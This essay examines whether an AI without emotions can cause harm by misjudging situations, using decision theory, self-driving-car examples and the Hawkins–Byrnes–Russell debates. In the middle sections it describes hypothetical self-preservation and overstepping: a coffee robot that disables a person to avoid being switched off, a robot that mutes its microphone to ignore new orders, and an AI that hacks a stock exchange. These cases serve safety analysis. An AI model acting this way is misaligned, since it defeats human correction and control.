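# Whether an AI system without human-like emotions can still do harm by misjudging a situation

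## What does it mean for an AI system to misjudge a situation?

An AI system misjudges a situation when it makes a harmful decision that it would not have made, with the same goals, had it been right about the situation. Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a child who is standing at the kerb of a residential street. To choose between driving on and slowing down, the car's software has to estimate whether the child is more likely to stay there or run out after a ball. If the estimate is wrong, the car can hit the child, even though injuring the child serves no goal it was given and nothing in it resembles anger or ambition.

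An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do serious damage without a motive, by misjudging where it is, what is in front of it or what will happen next. This is an objection to the argument, made by some researchers including the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, that a machine that models the world but has no emotions or drives of its own would not be dangerous. How widely it applies depends on what counts as a goal, a belief and an emotion, and experts disagree even about goals.

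### From the kerb to the brake

The car responds to the child in four steps. The first is sensing, in which cameras and other instruments take raw measurements. The second is situation assessment, in which the system uses those measurements to estimate what is present and what will happen next. Here, it estimates that a child is a metre from the road and may be about to move. The third is valuation, in which the system gives a weight to each possible outcome, so that a collision counts as very bad and a few seconds' delay as slightly bad. The fourth is action, in which the system chooses what to do and carries out that choice by braking or steering.

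Engineers have long divided automation in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, listed four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and implementing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so a system might analyse a scene by itself and leave the choice to a human. Valuation is not a separate function in their scheme and is presumably part of the decision. It is worth separating because a car may identify the child correctly and still put too little weight on her safety, and fixing that fault is very different from fixing a car that mistakes her for a litter bin.

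An error at one stage also affects the stages after it. If low sun washes out the camera image, the estimate leaves out a child who is in the road, and valuation and action then work correctly but treat the road as empty.

### The formula

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a standard rule for joining these steps. For each available action *a*, go through the possible situations *s*, multiply the probability of each by the value of what the action would lead to in it, and add up the results:

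$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The total is the action's expected value, or expected utility, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest total. Situation assessment supplies the probabilities *P*, and valuation supplies the values *U*. To connect the two, the system also needs some knowledge of cause and effect, since it has to predict what braking would do on a wet road before it can put a value on the result.

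This simple form assumes that the action does not change the probabilities, but sometimes it does. For example, a child may step into the street because the car has slowed. The general form of the rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, therefore uses the probability of each outcome given the action.

The Encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She can end up dry but carrying the umbrella, wet, or dry with her hands free. The table shows her choice under four sets of numbers. The first two rows come from the Encyclopedia. The third changes only the probability in the first row, and the fourth swaps the values of getting wet and staying dry with her hands free.

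| | Probability of rain | Value of encumbered / wet / free | Take umbrella | Leave it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 5 / 0 / 10 | 5 | 4 | take |
| Different weighing | 0.6 | 4 / 2 / 8 | 4 | 4.4 | leave |
| Different belief | 0.4 | 5 / 0 / 10 | 5 | 6 | leave |
| Different goal | 0.6 | 5 / 10 / 0 | 5 | 6 | leave |

The new weighing changes the choice, even though walking free is still the best outcome and getting wet is still the worst. So a car must take into account how much worse a collision is than a delay, as well as ranking it lower.

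The formula can still be useful even though few people do sums like these before a walk and a driving system built on a neural network may contain no identifiable probability or value. *Decision Theory*, an entry at Encyclopedia.com, explains that expected utility is a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure, and that a rational decision-maker need only act as if she were maximising it.

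### Wrong goal, wrong weighing, wrong belief

The table gives three different reasons why the walker leaves her umbrella at home, and an AI system can cause harm for the same three reasons. It has a wrong goal if its decisions tend to bring about an outcome that people do not want. Its weighing is wrong if it ranks the outcomes correctly but is badly wrong about how much more one matters than another. It has a wrong belief if it misjudges the situation, where "belief" means only the estimate on which the decision is based, whether or not machines have minds.

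We can tell a wrong belief from the other causes of an action by correcting the belief, keeping the goals and weights the same, and checking whether the action changes. The walker who put the chance of rain at 0.4 takes the umbrella once she learns it is 0.6, so she had misjudged the situation. The walker who likes getting wet already has the probability right and still goes out without an umbrella.

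The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a clearer case of a wrong goal, in which researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. At first the coin appeared in one particular place, and the system learned to go there. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old spot, and it would presumably have done the same even with a perfect estimate of the coin's position.

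Writers on AI safety draw the line between misjudgment and misalignment in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. This is broad enough to include a car that keeps failing to notice children, since its developers did not intend that. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) is stricter, and separates mistakes about goals, or about the limits on what a system may do, from "instrumental" mistakes about facts. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. In his example, a system meant to make money on the stock market loses it because it was mistaken about whether a share would rise. This is a failure of competence,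 since the system's objective was fine. He compares such failures to a nuclear plant melting down, and misalignment to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target.

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to sort failures into the two categories, and a footnote he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano shows why. Given the trading system's false beliefs, its owners would be better off if it were trying to lose money, so in that sense its goal was the faulty part. The test avoids this problem by stipulating which part gets repaired. This is reasonable because a goal changed to suit one false belief will do damage as soon as the belief is right.

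An accident may be preventable in more than one way. Suppose the walker who underestimates the rain had valued getting wet at −10 instead of 0. Leaving the umbrella would then score 2 and taking it would score 5, so she would have taken it despite her wrong forecast. Likewise, a car that weighted caution more heavily might have slowed for a child whose movements it had misread. The test can therefore establish that a correct belief would have prevented the harm, but not that only a correct belief would have done so.

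A judgement can be "correct" without predicting the outcome. Suppose a car puts the chance that a child will step out at one in a hundred, the chance really is one in a hundred, and the child steps out. The estimate was right, and the outcome was either bad luck or the result of giving that risk too little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the probabilities in the formula can stand for someone's confidence, for objective chances, or for the confidence that the evidence warrants. A car whose sensors never picked up a child behind a parked van may have made the best of its evidence. It was still wrong about what was on the street, which is enough for a misjudgement, whether or not anyone is to blame.

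A decision is usually said to harm a person if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures this as the expected gain in someone's wellbeing had the AI taken a default decision instead of the one it is considering, with the expectation calculated from the AI's own internal model. So if a child is in the road but missing from a car's internal model, the car will calculate that driving on harms nobody, and checking its plans for expected harm will not catch the error.

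### Whose knowledge counts

In the literature on advanced AI, the closest match to misjudgement is the category of "mistakes" in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). A system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so. The paper separates mistakes from misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out, unaware that the line needed maintenance.

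Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. They ask whether the reason for the harm lay inside the system and its training, where the system could in principle have predicted it, or outside in the environment. A reason can count as inside even if the system cannot put it into words, as long as a probe, a small program trained to read the system's internal activity, could detect it. Their example is a trading system whose training rewarded profit and punished insider trading only when somebody caught it. Such training might select for a system that "honestly" classes its own fraud as legitimate, which they count as misalignment. The test might instead count it as misjudgment, because the system might stop if one corrected the false belief and left its goals alone. The two approaches can give different answers when training has bent beliefs towards a reward, because the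 first depends on where the fault came from and the second on what would have prevented the act.

Watching what a system does is also not enough to apply the test. The walker who underestimates the rain and the walker who enjoys getting wet both leave the umbrella behind, and an observer could not tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a decision-maker as a reward function, which specifies its goals, plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all its biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much either, because a competent pursuit of one goal and a perfectly backwards pursuit of the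 opposite goal produce the same behaviour and are about equally simple to describe.

The mathematics was developed for human preferences, but it also applies to machines. To show that a car misjudged a child, an investigator needs evidence beyond the car's path, such as a record of how the software classified the child or a rerun of the scene with the correct classification. Without such evidence, the verdict depends on assumptions about what the car was built to do, though for a car those assumptions are usually safe.

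### Knowing the world and reading the case

A world model is what a system has learned about how things are and how they change, which it uses to predict. It consists of general knowledge, such as that children run after balls and that wet roads lengthen braking distances. A situation assessment is about a particular case, such as a specific child on a specific road. A system can have a lot of general knowledge and still misjudge a particular case.

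Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that jokes about death to a user without any information that the user is at a funeral. The system may have excellent knowledge of how people behave at funerals, but it can't apply that knowledge without the information that the user is at one. The same problem can occur in hospitals, where staff often pass on key information by word of mouth. A system with access only to the digital records can make bad decisions despite extensive medical knowledge.

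Armstrong and Mindermann use "world-model" for a description of an environment without the goals. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, a starting state, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. In their setting the decision-maker is given its current state, but a self-driving car has to estimate its state many times a second from incomplete measurements.

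Two technical terms help describe how that estimate can go wrong. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and those it encounters in use. The moved coin shows that such a shift can expose a wrong goal as well as a wrong belief. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 90 per cent confidence to a set of claims, nine in ten of them are true. Calibration is measured across many estimates, so a system can be well calibrated over a year of driving and still be badly wrong about one child.

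### Goals, emotions and tools

A goal is an outcome that a system's decisions tend to bring about, regardless of who gave it that goal. Not everyone would accept this broad definition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another counted as an AI goal any subtask that a system sets itself on the way to a human aim, such as moving a database from one language to another. The broad definition is useful because we can apply it without settling what happens inside the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the similar point that an optimisation procedure can rank actions without anything like human motivation, and that talking about what a system "wants" can hide the mechanism that selected its behaviour.

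The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, define emotion by two functions. The first is appraisal, in which a person evaluates an event as new or familiar, relevant to her concerns or not, controllable or not. The same event can frighten one person and excite another because they appraise it differently. The second function is to reorganise the response. In fear, attention narrows towards the threat, decisions speed up and the body prepares to move. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the emotion rather than after-effects. An emotion, then, is a state that involves appraising a situation as mattering in some way and changing attention, choice and action accordingly. This definition does not require conscious feeling, and the argument about misjudgement does not depend on whether a machine could feel anything.

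By this definition, valuation is not an emotion. A programmer can give a child's safety a very large weight in a car's software, and that weight will affect all the car's choices without narrowing its attention or rushing its decisions. A machine without emotions can therefore still have a full set of values in the sense the formula needs.

An *agent* is a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The self-driving car is an agent, even though its passenger chose the destination. A *tool AI* is a proposed system that would learn and answer questions but form no goals of its own, leaving people to act on its answers. It would still have to assess situations and could misjudge them, for example by answering that a street is clear when it isn't.

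## Does a machine without emotions have any way to do harm?

A machine without emotions can do harm, but the researchers who doubt this have a serious argument, and part of it withstands criticism. They point out that reasoning is different from wanting. Evolution made people want food, status and survival. A machine with intelligence but none of these wants, they argue, would have no reason to attack anybody.

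Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), bases his argument on the anatomy of the brain. The neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, makes up about 70 per cent of the brain's volume. Hawkins credits it with nearly everything we call intelligence, from vision to mathematics, and thinks it does all of this by learning a model of the world. Hunger, fear and aggression come from older structures underneath. He compares the neocortex to a map, which has no goals of its own and which a trader or a raider could use to find the same town.

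In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from the same year, he said that a machine could model the world deeply and not care whether anyone destroyed it. He insisted that he knew this from engineering, not intuition. In his view, a copy of the neocortex can no more decide that it would like to live than a computer can decide to add a new component to its own processor. He called the intelligence side of AI "not risky at all", but he fears machines that copy themselves and people who use AI badly. He made the same case in early 2025 in The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. There he added that somebody has to give the system its goals separately, and that this must be done carefully.

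In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI "never needed to evolve" and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate each other. They said that intelligence alone does not produce that drive, any more than horns do. In their words, "Intelligence does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it." *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, summarizes this view as saying that humans might have reason to fear intelligent aliens, which would have evolved, but not an intelligence that humans had made.

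The psychologist Steven Pinker blames the fear of an AI takeover on projection. In a passage reprinted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he complains that takeover stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence".

A machine that did not evolve lacks one source of dangerous drives, but there are others. The video-game system that went to the coin's old position had not evolved, yet it acquired a goal that its designers did not intend. Hawkins makes a more specific claim about a particular kind of machine, and gives a reason why goals could not arise inside it.

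### The argument from the brain

Hawkins asserted that an isolated neocortex would have no goals, but he didn't fully argue for this. The computer scientist Kjell Jørgen Hole tried to complete the argument. He reasoned that emotions originate outside the neocortex and that the neocortex needs emotions to create goals, so a neocortex cut off from the rest of the brain would create no goals.

Hole draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp for his claim about where emotions originate. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain reliably produces seven basic emotions, which Panksepp called seeking, lust, rage, fear, panic, care and play. All mammals seem to have the same seven, even though their neocortices vary widely in size and structure. This suggests that the emotions are older than the fully developed neocortex. People learn more complicated emotions, such as shame and compassion, but Hole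 regards these as combinations and modifications of the basic ones. He concludes that the neocortex can dampen an emotion but can't start one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Hawkins's book, warns that many neuroscientists reject the division of the brain into old and new parts. Birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and the human neocortex can't function without older parts such as the thalamus. Byrnes still thinks Hawkins's basic idea is right, but he would divide the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that steers the learning. Byrnes and Hole both think the brain can be divided, but they treat the amygdala differently. Byrnes puts it in the learning part, whereas Hole leaves it out of his proposed machine because of its role in emotion.

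Hole admits that he has only indirect support for the other premise, that goals need emotions, because nobody knows exactly where and how emotions arise in the older brain. He reasons that an animal without hunger or fear would not make the effort to eat or escape, so emotions probably set those goals. For social goals, he cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who made disastrous decisions after brain damage dulled their emotions.

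Hole also describes three cases in virtual reality. In one, a person puts on goggles for a roller-coaster ride, intending to enjoy it to the end, but feels sick and takes them off halfway through. The nausea has replaced her original goal with a new one. Hole calls these cases experiments, but he reports no participants or measurements, so they work better as thought experiments.

The roller coaster example shows that a feeling can create a goal, but not that every goal needs a feeling. To close this gap, Hole returns to Hawkins's theory of the neocortex. On that theory, the neocortex stores knowledge in "reference frames", map-like structures that record where the parts of a thing are and how it behaves. Thinking means moving from place to place in these frames, and each place supplies a partial result. Hole argues that these partial results are not goals because the neocortex did not set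 them in advance. He concludes that an isolated neocortex has no goals.

But that is the conclusion the two premises were supposed to establish. The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison with a map, and the evidence about emotions supports it less than it first seems to.

Hole's premise that goals need emotions also depends on what "emotion" means. Hole uses the word for any demand on the brain to satisfy a bodily need, conscious or not, and says that emotion and motivation largely overlap. If every motivating signal counts as an emotion, then goals need emotions almost by definition, and a reward signal in a computer might qualify as one. If the word has the narrower sense that Goldenberg and Gross give it, which includes changes in attention, then machines can clearly have goals without emotions, as the coin-seeking system did. In that case, Hole's premise might still be true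 of brains, but not of minds in general.

But if both premises hold, a machine that consisted only of an artificial neocortex would never start wanting to survive or to rule. This would rule out the familiar story in which a computer becomes clever enough, wakes up and turns on its makers. We could not conclude much from this about AI systems that work differently, and Hawkins and Clay stressed on The Jim Rutt Show how far their design is from deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

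It also would not apply to a complete machine, even one of Hole's. His tool AI has two permanent goals, to learn about the world and to answer questions, which he places inside the tool but outside its artificial neocortex. It also needs programmed curiosity, consisting of a detector for unfamiliar events, a monitor for learning progress, and a rule for when to give up. The finished tool therefore has goals, but Hole considers it safe because he thinks they are harmless and will not generate others. He accepts that a tool might pick up unintended goals from its human teachers and that testing might not catch them all.

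### Giving the map a destination

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that intelligence and motivation are separate, and that we might build a machine by copying the learning methods of the neocortex. He disagrees about what happens when engineers try to make that machine useful.

Hawkins says a map is inert on its own, so somebody has to put it inside something that acts before it can have any effect. He hopes to send intelligent robots to Mars to build a habitat for humans, and he notes that they would be useless if they sat idle, so they must have goals. Pinker's definition has the same implication, since an ability to find means to a goal does nothing without a goal.

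To illustrate how a goal might guide the neocortex, Hawkins imagines a hungry animal. Its neocortex recalls two places that had food in the past, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where tigers live. The neocortex presents both routes without preferring either. The older brain associates tigers with danger and releases cortisol and other chemicals that in effect make the neocortex drop the plan to cross the field.

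Byrnes draws this as a diagram with two boxes. The neocortex proposes plans, and a second box, which he calls the Judge, marks each plan as good or bad. All of the machine's goals depend on how the Judge marks plans, so the designers have to decide what to put in that box.

If the Judge were an intelligent system that understood the world, it would need a motivation of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes that it is a fairly simple program, which means it can't understand the plans it evaluates. Suppose a robot on Mars needs a machine to make oxygen. The machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, but there isn't any. The Judge has to favour promising ideas for finding a lubricant without understanding what a lubricant is.

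His solution, which he believes the human brain also uses, works backwards from the goal. The Judge starts with a high mark for a finished colony. When the neocortex imagines a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a colony, the Judge stores a high mark for the pattern of activity that stands for "oxygen machine". It then does the same for the gear and the lubricant. In this way a simple program can steer a far more intelligent system.

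Byrnes sees two ways this can fail. In outer misalignment, the Judge's rule may poorly capture what people want. He imagines a machine that runs a company and whose Judge rewards only a higher share price. It makes good business decisions for a year or two, then works out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price itself. In inner misalignment, the rule may be fine, but the stored marks no longer match it. The robot might keep pursuing lubricants when the Judge would reject the result if it evaluated it. Byrnes uses Hawkins as an example, because Hawkins's old brain supplies his motives, yet his book explains with approval how the neocortex can thwart it.

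One reader of the review objected that the Judge could be a complicated neural network, trained to recognise good and bad plans, with no need for motives. Byrnes replied that he was open to this but did not know how anyone would train it. He criticises Hawkins for treating the problem as routine design when, as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has solved it, though he doesn't claim that it is insoluble.

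Engineers could try to avoid the problem by leaving out the Judge and building a machine that learns only by predicting and then answers questions. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about this idea but came to doubt that such a machine could be very capable. He thinks people learn useful habits of thought, such as breaking a problem into parts or giving up on a dead end, because those habits lead to reward, so a system without rewards would have trouble learning them. He also thinks people want robots and won't be satisfied with a machine that only gives answers. He holds both opinions tentatively.

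Looking for a lubricant is an *instrumental subgoal*, something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Hole denies that his tools would form lasting subgoals, because he thinks their reasoning steps leave behind nothing for them to keep pursuing. But Hawkins expects his robots to do something very similar. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described a robot on Mars that has to repair a broken tool without a screwdriver and looks for something with the right properties, such as a nail clipper. A robot would need this ability to build things well. Finding a nail clipper is harmless, but it remains to be asked whether every useful subgoal is.

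### The coffee and the off switch

In a 2019 exchange with LeCun, Zador and others, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a very short argument that some machines without emotions can do harm. The exchange is preserved online as the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

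*Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces Russell's argument, which uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions whose results may be uncertain. The agent is a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Russell says that the robot will press it, though it has "no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct" and no hatred.

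The calculation takes two lines. Let a successful delivery be worth 1 and a failure 0. Let *p* be the probability that the person switches the robot off before it succeeds, and assume that nothing else can go wrong. Then

$$EU(\text{leave her alone}) = 1-p$$

$$EU(\text{disable her}) = 1$$

Disabling her scores higher for any *p* above zero, however small.

Now suppose the designers, to protect people, subtract a penalty *c* from the robot's score for disabling anyone. Disabling her then scores 1 − *c*, so the robot does it only if *p* exceeds *c*. A penalty of 0.05 protects her when the chance of a switch-off is 1 per cent, but not when it is 20 per cent. A much larger penalty would protect her in both cases. Russell's result is therefore certain within his model, but the model assumes that disabling the button carries no penalty and that the robot values nothing besides its goal.

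In the reply that Parlons Futur reproduces, LeCun summed up the argument as "a robot can't fetch you coffee if it's dead". He was not persuaded, and thought designers could build in safeguards that let people recover when a machine behaves badly. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* and the others found good points on both sides and a lot of confusion. Some of the disagreement is about engineering, because Russell was proving that the danger can exist without emotions while LeCun was asking whether any competent person would build such a robot.

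Hawkins doubts the story for two other reasons. A machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and he sees no reason to design one like that. It would also have to control enough of the world's resources to prevent people from stopping it.

Byrnes has an answer to the point about instructions. Suppose that the robot is fetching coffee and foresees that its owner is about to ask for tea instead. The Judge still contains the coffee goal, so it scores a plan in which the robot first turns off its microphone above one in which the robot hears the new order. This can happen because the designers failed to tell the robot, in a form that the Judge could apply, that later instructions matter more than the coffee, even though they never told it to ignore them. Hawkins's point about resources is stronger. Turning off a microphone takes very little power, but defeating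 everyone who might shut the robot down takes a great deal, so his objection is a much better argument against a global catastrophe than against a smaller accident.

The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against the related claim that a rational agent will try to keep its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent has not failed to take the means to any goal it has. This may be correct about rationality, but the coffee robot would still turn off the microphone, because it compares possible futures by the goal it has now. The paper's argument also seems not to apply to Russell's off switch, since switching a robot off does not change its goal.

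### A harmless goal and a wrong map

The coffee robot is dangerous because it has an accurate model of its situation, including the person's ability to switch it off and what the button will do. A machine can also do harm by misjudging its situation, even without a bad goal or subgoal.

If the tigers in the hungry animal example move from the field to the river, the animal's neocortex may still place them in the field. It then proposes the route along the river, the older brain finds nothing alarming in the proposal, and the animal walks into the tigers. The animal's goal and the older brain's judgment were fine, but the neocortex's map was wrong.

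The same thing can happen in a self-driving car. Suppose that its designers give a collision with a child a value of −1,000 and a short delay a value of −1, and that slowing down would certainly prevent the collision. The car should then slow down whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.1 per cent. On a certain street the chance is 2 per cent, so driving on has an expected value of −20, compared with −1 for slowing down. But the car estimates the chance at 0.05 per cent, which gives driving on an expected value of −0.5, and it does not slow down. Its goals are the ones its designers wanted, and it would slow down if its estimate were correct. This meets the definition of a misjudgement, and emotions play no part in the calculation.

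Hawkins would say that good design can prevent this. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his own car follows his directions until "it sees I'm about to hit something", and then ignores him and brakes. This safeguard is sensible, but it only works if the car detects the obstacle. If the car mistakes a child for a shadow, the same error causes both the driving and the safeguard to fail, though a second sensor might help.

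His theory of intelligence allows for such errors. In the same interview he described prediction as a way to learn "where our model is wrong". If he picked up a bottle of water and it felt hot, he would be surprised, look at it more closely and revise his model. That mistake would be harmless, but a car that makes a wrong prediction about a child may injure the child before it can revise its model. *A Thousand Brains* has a chapter called "False Beliefs", though it is in the part of the book about human intelligence, just after the chapter on the dangers of machines.

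A wrong belief can also set off the kind of subgoal that worried Russell. Suppose the coffee robot has a penalty of 0.05 for disabling a person, and the real chance that the person will switch it off is 1 per cent. A well-informed robot leaves her alone, but a robot with the same goals and penalty that wrongly puts the chance at 20 per cent disables her. So the robot's beliefs matter as well as the penalty its designers set.

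None of this refutes Hawkins on human extinction. He told Fridman that AI is "a dangerous technology", that he was "totally worried" about it, and that he disagreed with others only about whether AI would create an existential risk by itself. Zador and LeCun also wrote in Scientific American of "more mundane but far more likely risks", and nothing they say about domination rules out a car hitting a child.

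Hawkins claims that the intelligence side is not risky at all, and traces the danger to the way people apply the technology or to motives they add to it. That claim is hard to reconcile with a false estimate of where a child is going, because the error comes from the model of the world, which he compares to a harmless map. A wrong map does no harm until someone uses it, but the same is true of a raider's map, and people make maps in order to use them.

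Denying the machine direct control reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Hole's tools only answer questions, people check the answers, and the tools have no access to factories or transport. Yet he concedes that the tools' limited abilities and incomplete information prevent them from detecting every answer that would have intolerable effects. He relies on human experts and constant testing to limit the damage. His claim that the tools pose no existential risk depends on these safeguards as well as on the absence of emotions.

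Human checking works best when the person has information that the tool lacks. A doctor who asks a tool to recommend a drug will reject the recommendation if she remembers that the patient is allergic to that drug. If the allergy is missing from the records and nobody has told her about it, the recommendation will look sensible and she will probably prescribe the drug.

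## How can a system that knows the world well misread the case in front of it?

In the made-up example of the car and the child, a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, so the car should brake whenever the chance that the child steps out is above about 0.001. It drives on because it estimates that chance at 0.0005, when the true chance is 0.02.

The car would still brake if its estimate were 0.002, which is ten times too low. The estimate does harm here because it is forty times too low and the margin for error is only a factor of twenty. Designers could widen the margin by giving a collision a weight of 10,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.0001, and the car would then brake despite its bad estimate. But it would also brake hard for every child whose chance of stepping out really is 0.0005, which could be most of the children it passes, endangering whoever is driving behind. If the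 car's estimate is zero, no weight will make it brake.

### Six ways to arrive at 0.0005

The child may be somewhere the sensors can't see. Detecting nobody is evidence that nobody is there, but only to the extent that the sensors would have picked a child up. Say there is a 0.02 chance that a child is about to step out at this spot, that the sensors miss one in forty children in plain view, and that they never report a child who isn't there. If the car has a clear view and detects nobody, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

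$$P(\text{child} \mid \text{nothing detected}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.025}{0.02 \times 0.025 + 0.98} \approx 0.0005$$

This answer is right on an open road but badly wrong beside a parked van, because the sensors would miss every child behind the van. The 0.025 then becomes 1, and the result goes back to 0.02. A car that uses the open-road calculation next to a van wrongly treats seeing no child as evidence that no child is there.

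Now put the child in plain view, crouching in a green raincoat. Many recognition systems choose from a fixed list of categories. The network gives each category *k* a score *z*, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities that a self-driving car assigns to its categories always add up to one, so it has to divide them among those categories even when an object belongs to none of them. It might give a child in a raincoat a 97.5 per cent chance of being a litter bin and a 2.5 per cent chance of being a child. Bins don't step into the road, so the car multiplies 0.025 by 0.02, the chance that a child would step out, and gets 0.0005. Its knowledge of how children behave may be excellent, but that knowledge has hardly affected the result. Adding a category for unknown objects helps only if the car is then careful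 around them.

A car can also recognise the child but wrongly predict her next move. A simple predictor extrapolates from recent movement, so if she has stood still for two seconds, it predicts that she will stay still. But she has at least two possible next moves, staying on the kerb or going into the road. If the predictor outputs only the most likely one, it leaves out the 2 per cent chance that she goes into the road. If it averages her possible positions, it places her half a step off the kerb, where she would not be in either case.

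Errors also build up when a system feeds its own predictions back in to look further ahead. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, fifty steps in a row will all be right only about 60 per cent of the time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that predict text-based environments, reports a similar pattern, with accuracy close to its ceiling for single steps in structured settings but collapsing over many steps. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) argues that current models that generate driving video do not reliably follow the laws of physics, though the paper also promotes its own remedy.

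A self-driving car can identify every object correctly and still misjudge the scene. Perhaps one in 2,000 children standing at a kerb steps out in the next few seconds, so 0.0005 is a good estimate for children at kerbs in general. But if a child's ball has just rolled across the road, the probability might be 0.02. A car that still uses 0.0005 for that child is relying on P(steps out | child) when it needs P(steps out | child, ball).

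Language models make similar omissions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), researchers had five of them turn descriptions of situations into small formal models that a computer could run. Most of what four of the language models wrote belonged in the formal models (precision was 0.77 to 0.86), but those four included only 21 to 38 per cent of the structure the researchers expected.

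In the ball example, the training data presumably contained balls. After a distribution shift, the car may meet a scene unlike anything in its data. For example, a car might learn from summer footage that children lean forward and bend their knees before they run. That rule works in summer, but in January a padded snowsuit hides both signs, and the car mistakes a child who is about to run for one who is standing still. A system can also misjudge rare situations that were in its data, because training usually lowers the average error over all the examples, and a situation that makes up one example in a million barely affects that average.

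Overconfidence is different from the other five, because it takes away the protection against them. Suppose the car's reading of the scene gives 0.0005, but the car allows a 3 per cent chance that it has misread the scene and that the right figure is 0.02. Its overall estimate is then

$$0.97 \times 0.0005 + 0.03 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0011$$

which is above the threshold, so it brakes. At this kerb the car doesn't have to read the child correctly. It only has to doubt its reading a little. A car that is certain loses that protection, and it loses its fallback too, since a fallback such as slowing down starts only when the system registers that it is unsure. Neural networks can easily end up too certain, partly because training goes on rewarding a higher probability for the correct answer long after the network gets nearly all its training examples right.

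Real errors combine these causes. The training data doesn't cover the child in the snowsuit, and the car might also classify her as a rubbish bag with high confidence.

### Looking for the map of Manhattan

Hawkins compares a world model to a map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system that predicts well must have a good world model. They took records of taxi rides in Manhattan and turned each ride into an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, then north-east. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn. The networks never saw a map. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

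One network learned from the shortest routes between two points in the city, and another from random walks through it. Both did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues distrusted these measures, and a toy game shows why. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000. A program that knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are so rarely full. So the researchers used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves are legal after both, and a network with an accurate map should treat them alike. On this test, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk network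 0.50. When the researchers tried to reconstruct a map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's chosen turns with other legal turns picked at random. The table gives the share of routes that stayed legal all the way to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 75% |
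|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

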